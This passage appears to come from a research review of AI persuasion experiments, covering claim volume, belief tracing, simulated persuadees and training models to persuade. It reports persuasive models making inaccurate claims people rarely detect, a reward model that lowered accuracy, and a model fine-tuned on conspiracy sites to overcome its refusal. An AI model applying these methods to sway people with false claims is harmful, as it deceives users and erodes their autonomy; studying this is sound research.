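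The human persuaders within each group differed little in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If some were much better at reading people, it made little difference to their results. In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on information, and the AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were.

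Another experiment suggests the same. In *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview published by the University of British Columbia, a researcher says GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person. The researcher attributes much of GPT-4's persuasiveness to practical help, such as recommending particular vegan brands.

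In their second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the debaters a coaching tool. They could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, look at their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. That gap was half a point or nearly two points smaller than the gap for uncoached debaters, depending on which estimate for the uncoached debaters one uses. The difference may not be due to coaching alone, because the two groups took part in different experiments.

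### Limiting the AI's speed and length

The same experiment included an AI whose messages were about as short and slow as a debater's. The models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day until the overall average matched the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unlimited AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
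| Debaters without coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters with coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | Less than 1 second | 0 |

The limit cut the number of claims from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The AI could still read and respond to every reply, so if it had beaten the debaters by using replies better, it should have kept at least some of its lead. The lead therefore probably came from how much and how quickly it could write.

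Replies may have been useful to the AI even though it only tied with the debaters, who were using them too. The result would be a tie whether both sides gained five points from adapting to people or neither gained anything. The limited AI moved people by roughly 10 points compared with the control group, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from responding to their replies. Hiding the replies from a second group of limited AIs would have tested that.

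The limit also changed both message length and delay. A wait of a minute and a half gives people time to think of counterarguments or lose interest, so some of the drop may be due to the delay rather than the number of claims. Testing short and long messages at both speeds would separate the two effects.

Short messages may also leave less room for adaptation. In 55 words, a chatbot can tell the nurse that the charge wouldn't apply at five in the morning, but it has little space to explain why the hours are unlikely to change or to answer her next objection. Part of what the AI lost may therefore have been its ability to answer people fully. Participants' ratings partly support this. With the limit, their sense of being understood fell by 7 points out of 100, although their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell further, by about 12 points each.

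Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation for differences in persuasive effect. Across the 13 groups of human and AI conversations they compared, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of these differences. On this scale, going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 percent. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

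The team suggests three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a large number may make a case look strong, or more claims may make a person more likely to hear the argument that matters most to them. The third reason matches the hidden-objection model. If it is right, a persuader who had to keep messages short would benefit more from choosing the right argument.

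### How many claims would match a conversation

The 2025 estimate of 0.30 points per additional claim (0.23 to 0.38) also gives a rough idea of how many claims it would take to produce the advantage of a conversation over a 200-word message. For GPT-4o, whose advantage was 2.94 points, the answer is

2.94 / 0.30 ≈ 10 claims.

For GPT-4.5, whose advantage was 3.60 points, the figure is 12 claims. The uncertainty in the slope gives ranges of 8 to 13 for GPT-4o and 9 to 16 for GPT-4.5. These numbers are well above the average of 5.6 claims per conversation, although the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when told to use facts.

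The slope is correlational, even though the researchers assigned the instructions at random. An instruction to use facts changes more than the number of claims, for example by encouraging the model to explain things clearly or correct misunderstandings. If those changes also persuade people, each claim adds less than 0.30 points, and a conversation would need even more claims to have the same effect.

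The speed and length limit gives a lower estimate of the effect per claim. It removed about 25 claims and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, matching the conversations' persuasive effect would take about 18 additional claims for GPT-4o and 21 for GPT-4.5. The estimate may be lower because of diminishing returns, since the thirtieth claim in a conversation probably adds less than the third.

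The logarithmic scale allows for diminishing returns. If the entire 4.2-point drop came from having fewer claims, each doubling of the number of claims would be worth

4.2 × ln 2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

To gain 2.94 or 3.60 points, a conversation would then need 2.2 or 2.6 times as many claims as the message. If the message contained three claims, the conversation would need seven or eight, which is not far above the average of 5.6. Volume could therefore explain nearly all of the conversational advantage if this curve is right, but perhaps only half if each claim adds a constant 0.30 points. Neither calculation is a reliable guide to how much of the advantage is left for adaptation to explain, because the two sets of experiments used different models and the curve ignores any separate effect of the delay.

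### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

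Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The AI's effect was about three times as large as the canvassers', although canvassers who normally work face to face may be at a disadvantage in a text chat.

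This experiment had no limited AI, so it can't show whether volume was again the reason. Earlier research the team cites found that conversations with a lot of information changed attitudes more but were less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest difference, 15 points out of 100, was in whether their partner had helped them form a concrete plan to give. A model could help someone form a plan by responding to what they said, but the ratings may also reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

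At the follow-up 5 to 10 months later, 1.9 points of the AI's effect on attitudes remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

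Some of the AI's advantage over human persuaders therefore lasted, whereas GPT-4o's lead over a short message had almost disappeared after a month. But the human persuaders also had conversations, so this result doesn't show that the effect of talking to an AI lasts longer than the effect of reading a text.

### Arguing back less with an AI

A persuader can learn from objections only if people raise them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. People argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they were persuaded more.

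Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people described AI as having no real opinions or as having fixed ones, and trying to persuade such a partner seems pointless. The people who argued less gave the model fewer objections to work with, yet it was more persuasive. The drop in resistance evidently mattered more than any loss of feedback. But the label affected both how much people revealed and how open they were to the other side, so this doesn't show that objections are useless to a persuader.

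The effect of the label may depend on the subject. People seldom have strong feelings about when to exercise. With believers in conspiracy theories, Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between describing the same model as an AI and describing it as a human expert. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, though, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. This was only a correlation, and some may have guessed it was an AI because its arguments were good.

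The speed and length limit may also have made people argue back more. Participants rated the limited AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unlimited one, and Tomaino's result suggests that people may argue back more when they think they are talking to a human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to argue back. If the limit made people more resistant in either way, the loss of 25 claims accounts for less than the full 4.2 points.

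## Turn-by-turn records of belief and strategy

Suppose two people talk to a chatbot about a congestion charge, and each person's support rises from 40 to 52 out of 100. One person's support reaches 52 after the chatbot's first message and stays there. The other's doesn't change until the chatbot answers her question about night shifts. Only the second pattern suggests that the person's replies helped the chatbot persuade her, but ratings taken only before and after the chat would be the same for both people.

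A rating after every message makes it possible to split the change. If b_0 is the rating before the chat, b_1 the rating after the persuader's first message and b_T the final one, then

b_T − b_0 = (b_1 − b_0) + (b_T − b_1).

The first part can't depend on the person's later replies. If people would have stayed at b_1 without the further messages, the average of the second part is therefore an upper limit on the gain from those replies.

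### Ratings after every message

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that asks people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after each message they receive. The persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, was allowed to lie and argued against people's initial view in messages of at most 300 characters.

The most detailed analysis covers 84 Americans who each received four messages about whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm sorted their records into two groups. The 44 people in the first group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, while the 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. The second group's beliefs shifted a lot early on, then partly shifted back and levelled off.

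The two groups may not be distinct kinds of people, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups and it would have split even a smooth range of responses. They also note that the split depends largely on the total amount of movement. People who started out more convinced of the claim were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because they had more room to change.

The early movement suggests that later feedback added little for the people who moved most. This fits *Just the Facts*, where a single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. Later feedback also seems to have added little for the people who barely moved. GPT-5 had three more messages to find a better argument for them, and the hidden-objection model predicts that some would change their minds late, once GPT-5 had found the right one. GPT-5 also couldn't make up for a poor choice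 of argument by covering everything, because each message was limited to 300 characters. Either group's average could still hide a few people who moved late.

People's replies may have been useful to GPT-5 even though the average rating drifted back after the first message. Without the later messages, people might have returned all the way to their original view, in which case GPT-5's answers to their replies would have preserved part of the change that the first message produced. Testing this would require a group that received only the first message and rated the claim at the same intervals.

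Repeated rating may also have shaped the result. The researchers warn that it can change people's behaviour and encourage them to settle on an answer. Someone who has just typed 35 may not want to type 60 two minutes later, and this wish to be consistent would make most of the change appear early. Repeated rating could also make people think harder about the belief. One solution would be to stop each conversation after a randomly chosen message and ask for a single final rating. Comparing people who stopped at different points would show how belief changes on average during a conversation.

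### A simulated persuadee with explicit beliefs

Human participants are expensive, so many researchers test persuaders on language models that play the person being persuaded. The PersuasionTrace team built a different kind of simulated person around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with probabilities that depend on one another. In the network for the social media claim, a person who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. The team built networks for 27 claims, with an average of three or four related beliefs each. A language model proposed the beliefs and the links between them, and another supplied the probabilities.

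The simulated persuadee handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It estimates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program updates the probabilities in the network. Each simulated person responds to only one of the three kinds of appeal, so the same claim has more force with some than with others.
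3. A language model reads the new beliefs and the conversation so far, and writes a reply.

The second step works much like Bayes' rule. If φ is the claim's force for this person, *r* its relevance to a belief and *p* its support for the persuader's side, the program calculates

f = φ r / 3 and u = 2(p − 0.5).

A positive *u* multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + f u, and a negative *u* divides them by 1 + f |u|. Suppose a claim about attention spans has φ = 2, r = 0.9 and p = 0.9. Then f = 0.6 and u = 0.8, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.48, and a belief with a 50 percent probability rises to about 60 percent. If the person has an 80 percent chance of accepting the main claim when holding this belief and a 30 percent chance otherwise, the probability of the main claim rises from 55 to 60 percent.

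The team compared this persuadee with two that ran on a language model alone. One had only an ordinary prompt, and the other also had a description of the network. The table shows the results converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Plain language model | Language model with network description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness score (real people: 80.0) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
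| Average error in reproducing real people's beliefs | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Difference in movement between arguing for and against a claim | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| Additional movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 |

The human-likeness scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4, so they show only that the network's records looked about as human to GPT-5.4 as real ones did. When the researchers started the three simulators with the beliefs of particular people, the simulators predicted those people's outcomes with almost equal accuracy. Using the outcome of another person with similar initial beliefs was about as accurate, with an error of 15.1 points. The test covered a single claim, and the researchers treat the result as a pilot.

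### When the simulated person gives in too easily

The persuader in the last row of the table ignores replies and writes only that the proposition is true, or that it is false, at every turn. It shifted the beliefs of both language-model persuadees more than GPT-5 did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the plain language model's belief at about 3 percent, while repetition raised it to 92 percent.

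The researchers then compared the repeating persuader with five leading models. It ranked second of six against the plain language model and first against the language model with the network description, but last against the Bayesian network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive against the Bayesian network than against the other two.

An experimenter therefore can't use a persuadee that yields to repetition to test whether adaptation helps. A persuader that never reads the replies would do as well as one that does, so the experimenter might conclude that replies are worthless. Training a model against such a persuadee could also teach it to repeat itself. The network's ranking is more plausible, but GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations, so the study doesn't show how real people would respond to four repetitions of a bare claim.

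### What a model can detect in a dialogue

Before a model can use someone's state of mind, it has to detect signs of it in the text. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes to test whether a model's internal activity contains such signs. The researchers had a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, process dialogues written by GPT-4o, and trained the probes on Llama's internal activity. They then applied the probes to conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, and to dialogues between simulated people.

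In the charity conversations, which involved real people and had about 20 turns, the probes best separated success from failure around the middle. In conversations with simulated people, they did poorly until the last one or two turns, then became almost perfect. The simulated persuadees typically stayed sceptical until the end and then gave in, while the real ones tended to announce their decision halfway through and then exchange pleasantries. The peak marks when people state a decision, which may be later than when they made it. The charity conversations also included few failures, so the researchers added some that GPT-4.1 had written.

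Between the third and fifth turns, signs of very low agreeableness or high neuroticism identified many of the people who would refuse to donate, with few false alarms. Signs of high agreeableness did not help identify those who would donate. In one conversation, the agreeableness estimate fell sharply when the person asked a clarifying question. A persuader that read the question the same way would mistake interest for resistance.

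These results don't show that a persuader uses the information, because Llama only processed finished transcripts. To test this, researchers would have to alter the relevant internal activity in a model while it was persuading someone and see whether its next message changed.

### Personalization levels off before persuasion

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated people with hidden profiles covering features such as occupation, personality and speaking style. The models debated opinions taken from Reddit, counselled people with personal problems and made everyday requests. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played all the simulated people and judged the conversations, giving separate scores out of nine for how well the persuader had personalized its messages and how much effect they had.

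In a longer test, five models debated for six turns, and the judge scored the conversation after each turn. Personalization scores stopped rising before effect scores did. Stronger models' effect scores kept rising in the later turns, while weaker models levelled off sooner and sometimes repeated themselves. The later gains may therefore have come more from additional arguments than from a better fit to the person. But the conversation was longer each time the judge scored it, and the judge may have given higher scores just for length.

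Han and colleagues also gave the persuaders the hidden profiles, which raised the effect score by 18 percent on average. In another test, with two persuaders, a separate model inferred a profile from the dialogue and gave it to the persuader. This raised the effect score by 6.4 percent when DeepSeek-V3.2 inferred the profile, and by 9.1 percent when a much smaller model trained for the task did. The persuaders could already read the same replies, so they had evidently not been making full use of them.

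A profile of the wrong person helped little on average, which supports the idea that accurate information mattered. The evidence is less clear for debates in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was the persuader. Its effect score was 4.81 without a profile, 5.17 with a wrong one and 5.64 with one it inferred itself. The wrong profile therefore produced more than 40 percent of the gain seen with the inferred one, perhaps because any profile leads the model to write more personally.

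Among real participants in the British studies, a profile increased persuasion by only about 5 percent. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but experiments with simulated people probably overstate the value of profiles. A simulated person's profile is part of the instructions that determine how it behaves, so an argument that fits the profile has an advantage. A real lab technician may hold an opinion for reasons unrelated to the job.

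In Ψ-Bench's small human check, five people described themselves and held 50 conversations with a persuader, which also talked to simulated versions of them. The scores for the real and simulated conversations were similar on average and moderately correlated (0.45 to 0.50). The judge model gave all the scores, so they don't show whether the five people changed their minds.

### A game that volume can't win

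In most persuasion experiments, a model can succeed by offering many arguments, even if it doesn't understand the person. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which this approach fails. The persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The target likes some of these effects, dislikes others, and doesn't know four of the nine facts about them.

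Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but the other two would make a rival proposal more attractive, so a persuader that discloses everything loses. In the hidden version of the game, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and wants before deciding what to reveal. In the revealed version, this information is on the screen.

The target was a scripted program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything and always chose the best proposal given what it knew. If a persuader makes *n* disclosures at random, allowing for repeats, its chance of winning is

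(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of including both useful ones. Their product peaks at 7.5 percent, with six disclosures.

Human persuaders won 29 percent of the hidden games. OpenAI's o1-preview did not do reliably better than 10 percent, which the researchers had set as a generous estimate of chance. In the revealed games, it won 78 percent and the humans 22 percent. The model was good at working out which facts to disclose only when it didn't have to find out about the target first.

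In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. Some of these people had to act on values the researchers assigned them, and others acted on their own values.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, hidden | Human persuaders, revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
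| Scripted program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

In the hidden games, o3 disclosed between 4.4 and 5.3 facts per game, whoever the target was. It asked the program 4.7 questions on average, but asked people fewer than one. This approach worked on people but failed with the program. The researchers calculated that the program, if given what o3 told the people with assigned values, would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2 percent of the hidden games.

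People may have been easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. When two proposals were equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. Persuaders could also try to change what people valued. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

o3 asked few questions, but people also volunteered what they knew and wanted, so it may have adapted to them without asking. But if o3 had used what people volunteered to choose the right facts, the same disclosures should have persuaded the program far more often. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their beliefs and desires.

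The figures for people are much less precise than those for the program. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't match the values on record, which removed more than 70 percent of o3's games against people with their own values. The model's 94 percent success rate is based on 18 games, and the difference between its hidden and revealed games was no longer significant when the team relaxed the exclusions. Also, o3 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might ask better questions.

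### Strategies in conversations with voters

Transcripts of persuasive conversations with real people avoid the problems of simulated people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts vote on legalizing psychedelics. In the US presidential experiment and the main Canadian version, the AI had information about each person before it sent its first message: which candidate they preferred, how likely they were to vote, which issue they cared about most, and their written reasons.

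Two language models rated the conversations for 27 strategies, such as presenting evidence, building rapport or stirring up anger. The list omits answering objections, the strategy most relevant to adaptation. Lin and colleagues call this strategy "extremely endogenous" because an AI can use it only when people raise objections, and those people are probably harder to persuade.

The team also randomly varied the AI's instructions, which gives better evidence than the ratings. In Canada, conversations in favour of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when the AI had to avoid specific facts. In conversations in favour of his opponent Mark Carney, having to avoid specific facts made no significant difference.

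In Poland, another version of the AI, which did not personalize its messages, used less storytelling and empathetic listening and made fewer attempts to build rapport. Neither this version nor one without facts differed significantly from the ordinary version in its effect on which candidate people intended to vote for, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a considerable difference. The ordinary version increased Rafał Trzaskowski supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and the version without personalization did significantly worse. So personalization may matter more for getting supporters to vote than for changing people's choice of candidate.

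In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using arguments about the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. Conversation again persuaded more than a single message, though the video also differed in medium, length and author.

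The researchers used the instruction that had worked best in the British studies, which was to rely on facts, and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, it increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Relying on facts evidently doesn't help every model, which weakens the case that the volume of facts generally explains AI persuasion. But the instruction changes how a model argues as well as how much it says, so the drop for GPT-5 doesn't show that additional facts make a model less persuasive.

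To find out what persuasive conversations had in common, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. Each additional rating point for suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with a shift 0.379 steps larger on a five-step attitude scale, or about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Responding directly to people's earlier claims and asking about their situation were also associated with larger shifts. Challenging or rebutting people was associated with shifts 0.334 steps smaller, and citing sources and numbers had almost no association with the size of the shift.

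### Why successful tactics may not cause success

A chatbot's tactics may be a result of the person's receptiveness and have no effect of their own. It is more likely to suggest calling a representative after someone has started to agree, and it rebuts people who disagree. These records therefore don't show that a chatbot should respond to people's claims, suggest actions and avoid rebuttals.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 receptive people each move 15 points and 50 resistant people each move 2, whatever the chatbot does. The chatbot suggests an action to 40 of the receptive people and 5 of the resistant ones. The people who receive a suggestion move 13.6 points on average, and the others move 4.4. Suggesting an action appears to add 9.2 points, although it has no effect.

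For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. They found almost the same associations when they compared only conversations by the same model with the same instructions, so differences between models or instructions do not explain the results. But what people write is one of the main reasons a model's tactics differ between conversations with the same instructions, so this comparison does not solve the problem of receptiveness.

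The bias can also hide a benefit. Suppose resistant people move 5 points when the chatbot answers their objections and 2 when it doesn't, while receptive people raise no objections and move 15. Conversations with answered objections would still look less successful than those without objections, and a chatbot that learned from the correlation would stop using a tactic that works. In 32 PersuasionTrace conversations and 750 of the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, appeals to the speaker's credibility were also associated with less persuasion. Such appeals may put people off, or persuaders may use them when their other arguments are failing.

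Adjusting for people's initial attitudes helps only partly, because two people who both start at 40 can differ in how open they are to persuasion. A better test would randomize the tactic within the conversation. After a person's reply, the model could write one message that responds to it and another, equally long, that continues the argument without using it. The software would send one at random and then ask for a new rating. Receptive and resistant people would be equally likely to get either message, so the average difference in the next rating would measure the immediate effect of responding to the reply. The experiment would need many conversations, since one message may change the rating by only a point or two.

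## Training a model to persuade compared with adapting in conversation

A persuader can't tell from one conversation that a tactic adds two points on average, because people differ by far more than that in how much their views change. Training can pick up such small effects because it draws on thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. In the British studies, the most successful training method made open models, whose weights anyone can download, 2.32 points more persuasive, but added only 0.63 points for models from leading developers. Part of this gain may come from making better use of people's replies, which complicates comparing training with adaptation.

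### Copying good conversations or choosing good replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested two kinds of persuasion training. One, supervised fine-tuning, changes a model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the persuader wrote in example conversations. The only examples used were the 9,270 highly persuasive conversations.

For the other method, the team trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move, given the conversation up to some point. Each time a participant in a later study sent a message, the speaking model wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the third study). The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

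This procedure, best-of-k selection, leaves the speaking model's weights unchanged. The participant never sees anything that the model couldn't have written without the training, only a better choice from what it might have written. The benefit therefore depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects, the top-scoring candidate beats an average one by about

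ρ σ c_k,

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If a model keeps writing nearly identical replies, σ is close to zero and even a perfect reward model has nothing useful to choose from.

The second study tried both methods, separately and together, on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Without persuasion training, conversations moved people 7.3 points. The reward model added 2.32 points, or 32 percent. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.230), and the two methods showed no sign of reinforcing each other. With the reward model, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

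The reward model helped much less with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which their developers had already trained extensively for general use. The estimated effects were −0.08 points in the second study and 0.80 in the third, for an average of 0.63 on top of 9.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suspect that these models' replies are more alike, which would mean a smaller σ in the formula. The larger number of candidates in the third study can't explain its better result, because it would increase any gain by only about 15 percent.

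The researchers consider their results a lower bound for what a reward model can do, because all the candidates for a given reply followed the same instruction, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. A reward model that could choose between a story and a statistic would have had more varied candidates.

Fine-tuning may have failed because a conversation can rank among the most persuasive when the person was simply easy to persuade. A model that copies such conversations learns what a persuader writes to receptive people, which may not help persuade anyone else.

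Best-of-k selection is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares candidate messages for the same person at the same moment. Its training data also benefits from the randomness in how a language model generates messages. Two people with identical prompts and transcripts could receive different messages by chance, and a difference in how much their views changed would reflect the messages. In practice no two transcripts match, so the reward model has to generalize from similar ones, but the data is still better evidence than a plain correlation between tactics and success.

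### What the reward model changed

With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The logarithmic curve from the experiments with debaters gives about 0.7 points if the models started from the average of 5.6 claims. By either estimate, most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have picked better arguments in general, or replies that better fitted what the person had just written. Its input included the whole dialogue, so it could do both.

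Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning raised it by 4.89 points. The team had trained the reward model to predict only how far people's views moved, so it was not trained to score a persuasive claim lower for being false.

A much larger change came from OpenAI's own training. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in their training after the initial stage of learning from text. For comparison, they estimate that using ten times as much computing power in that initial stage would add 1.59 points. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

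OpenAI has not published details of this training, and nothing in the study suggests that persuasion was its aim. The newer model makes far more claims when told to use facts, so it may persuade better because it is more informative or just more talkative. The 3.50 points show how much general training can change a model's persuasiveness, but they don't measure what training on persuasion data adds.

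Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, instruction, personalization and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 percent of these were inaccurate.

### Training without any replies

Fine-tuning did increase persuasion in an experiment with static texts. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico and Washington, DC should become states. Most groups read texts by versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The team first fine-tuned the model on conspiracy websites because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then fine-tuned one version further on persuasive arguments. Another version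 had the same fine-tuning and then preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of more and less persuasive arguments for the same claim.

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations), though the results are consistent with a small benefit.

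Readers had no way to respond, so training can evidently help without live feedback. But the comparison model was a weak starting point because its earlier training had taught it to imitate conspiracy websites. Fine-tuning may only have restored its ability to argue competently. The open models in the British studies had ordinary chat training and were already persuasive before any fine-tuning, so there was less to repair.

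Dalmiere and colleagues also found that texts by GPT-4 moved people no further than neutral texts did (0.055 against 0.056). That is hard to reconcile with the British studies, where a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points. The texts or the measure may have been unusual, so the size of the training effect is uncertain too.

### Learning from whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. If the reward comes at the end of a conversation, training can reinforce a question that persuaded nobody by itself but led to a better argument two turns later. A model could therefore learn the kind of policy that solves a POMDP without explicitly calculating it. This takes a great many conversations, which researchers usually generate with simulated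 persuadees.

An early system learned to ask questions in this way, though not for persuasion. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023), GPT-3.5 generated descriptions of various kinds of people and dialogues with them, then revised the dialogues so that the people revealed their needs only gradually. GPT-2, a much smaller model, learned from these dialogues. Twelve users compared the trained GPT-2 with GPT-3.5 as a teacher and as a travel agent. They rated GPT-2's questions 4.0 out of 5 in both roles, while GPT-3.5's scored 3.3 as a teacher and 2.9 as a travel agent.

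In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters to persuade. They started with 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. A language model reviewed each conversation and suggested better messages for the persuader. Another model wrote how the conversation might have continued, and the team estimated the resulting donation. They then trained the Llama model on both the real and the rewritten conversations.

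Simulated donors gave this model $0.85 on average, more than twice the $0.40 they gave GPT-3.5 with careful instructions. Fifteen real people agreed to give an average of $0.57 to the trained model and $0.51 to GPT-3.5. With so few people, and standard deviations of $0.75 and $0.40, the six-cent difference could easily be chance. Half the simulated donors were designed to be unfriendly or sceptical, and the trained model was especially good with sceptics, so its advantage may have been smaller with real people if they were friendlier. Still, the comparison shows that a large gain in simulation doesn't guarantee a similar gain with real people.

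Like best-of-k selection, the method in *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) leaves the speaking model unchanged. The researchers trained a small network on 2,500 simulated conversations about donations. Before each message, GPT-4 drafts a plan and describes two good and two bad possible outcomes. The network estimates the probability of each outcome, and GPT-4 can then revise the plan. In one conversation, the donor called donations a waste of money, and GPT-4 planned to describe the charity's achievements. The network estimated an 11 percent chance that the donor would become interested and a 58 percent chance that they would remain unconvinced. GPT-4 then revised the plan to offer evidence of how the charity handles its money instead.

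Sceptical simulated donors gave an average of $0.87 with this method and $0.54 when GPT-4 reasoned without the network. When the network supplied only a single estimate of success, the results were about as good as with ordinary prompting. Apparently, GPT-4 could improve a plan only when it was given information about what might go wrong.

### Training a model to use what it knows about a person

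The clearest evidence that training and adaptation interact comes from *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025), which trained models with 3 billion parameters to debate a simulated persuadee. After every reply, the persuadee rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim from 0 to 4. If these ratings are *a* and *b*, its agreement score is

S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8.

The reward for a message that raises the score from S to S′ is (S′ − S) / (1 − S), the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the persuadee moved. If the ratings are 1 and 3 before a message and 2 and 2 after it, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the reward is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third.

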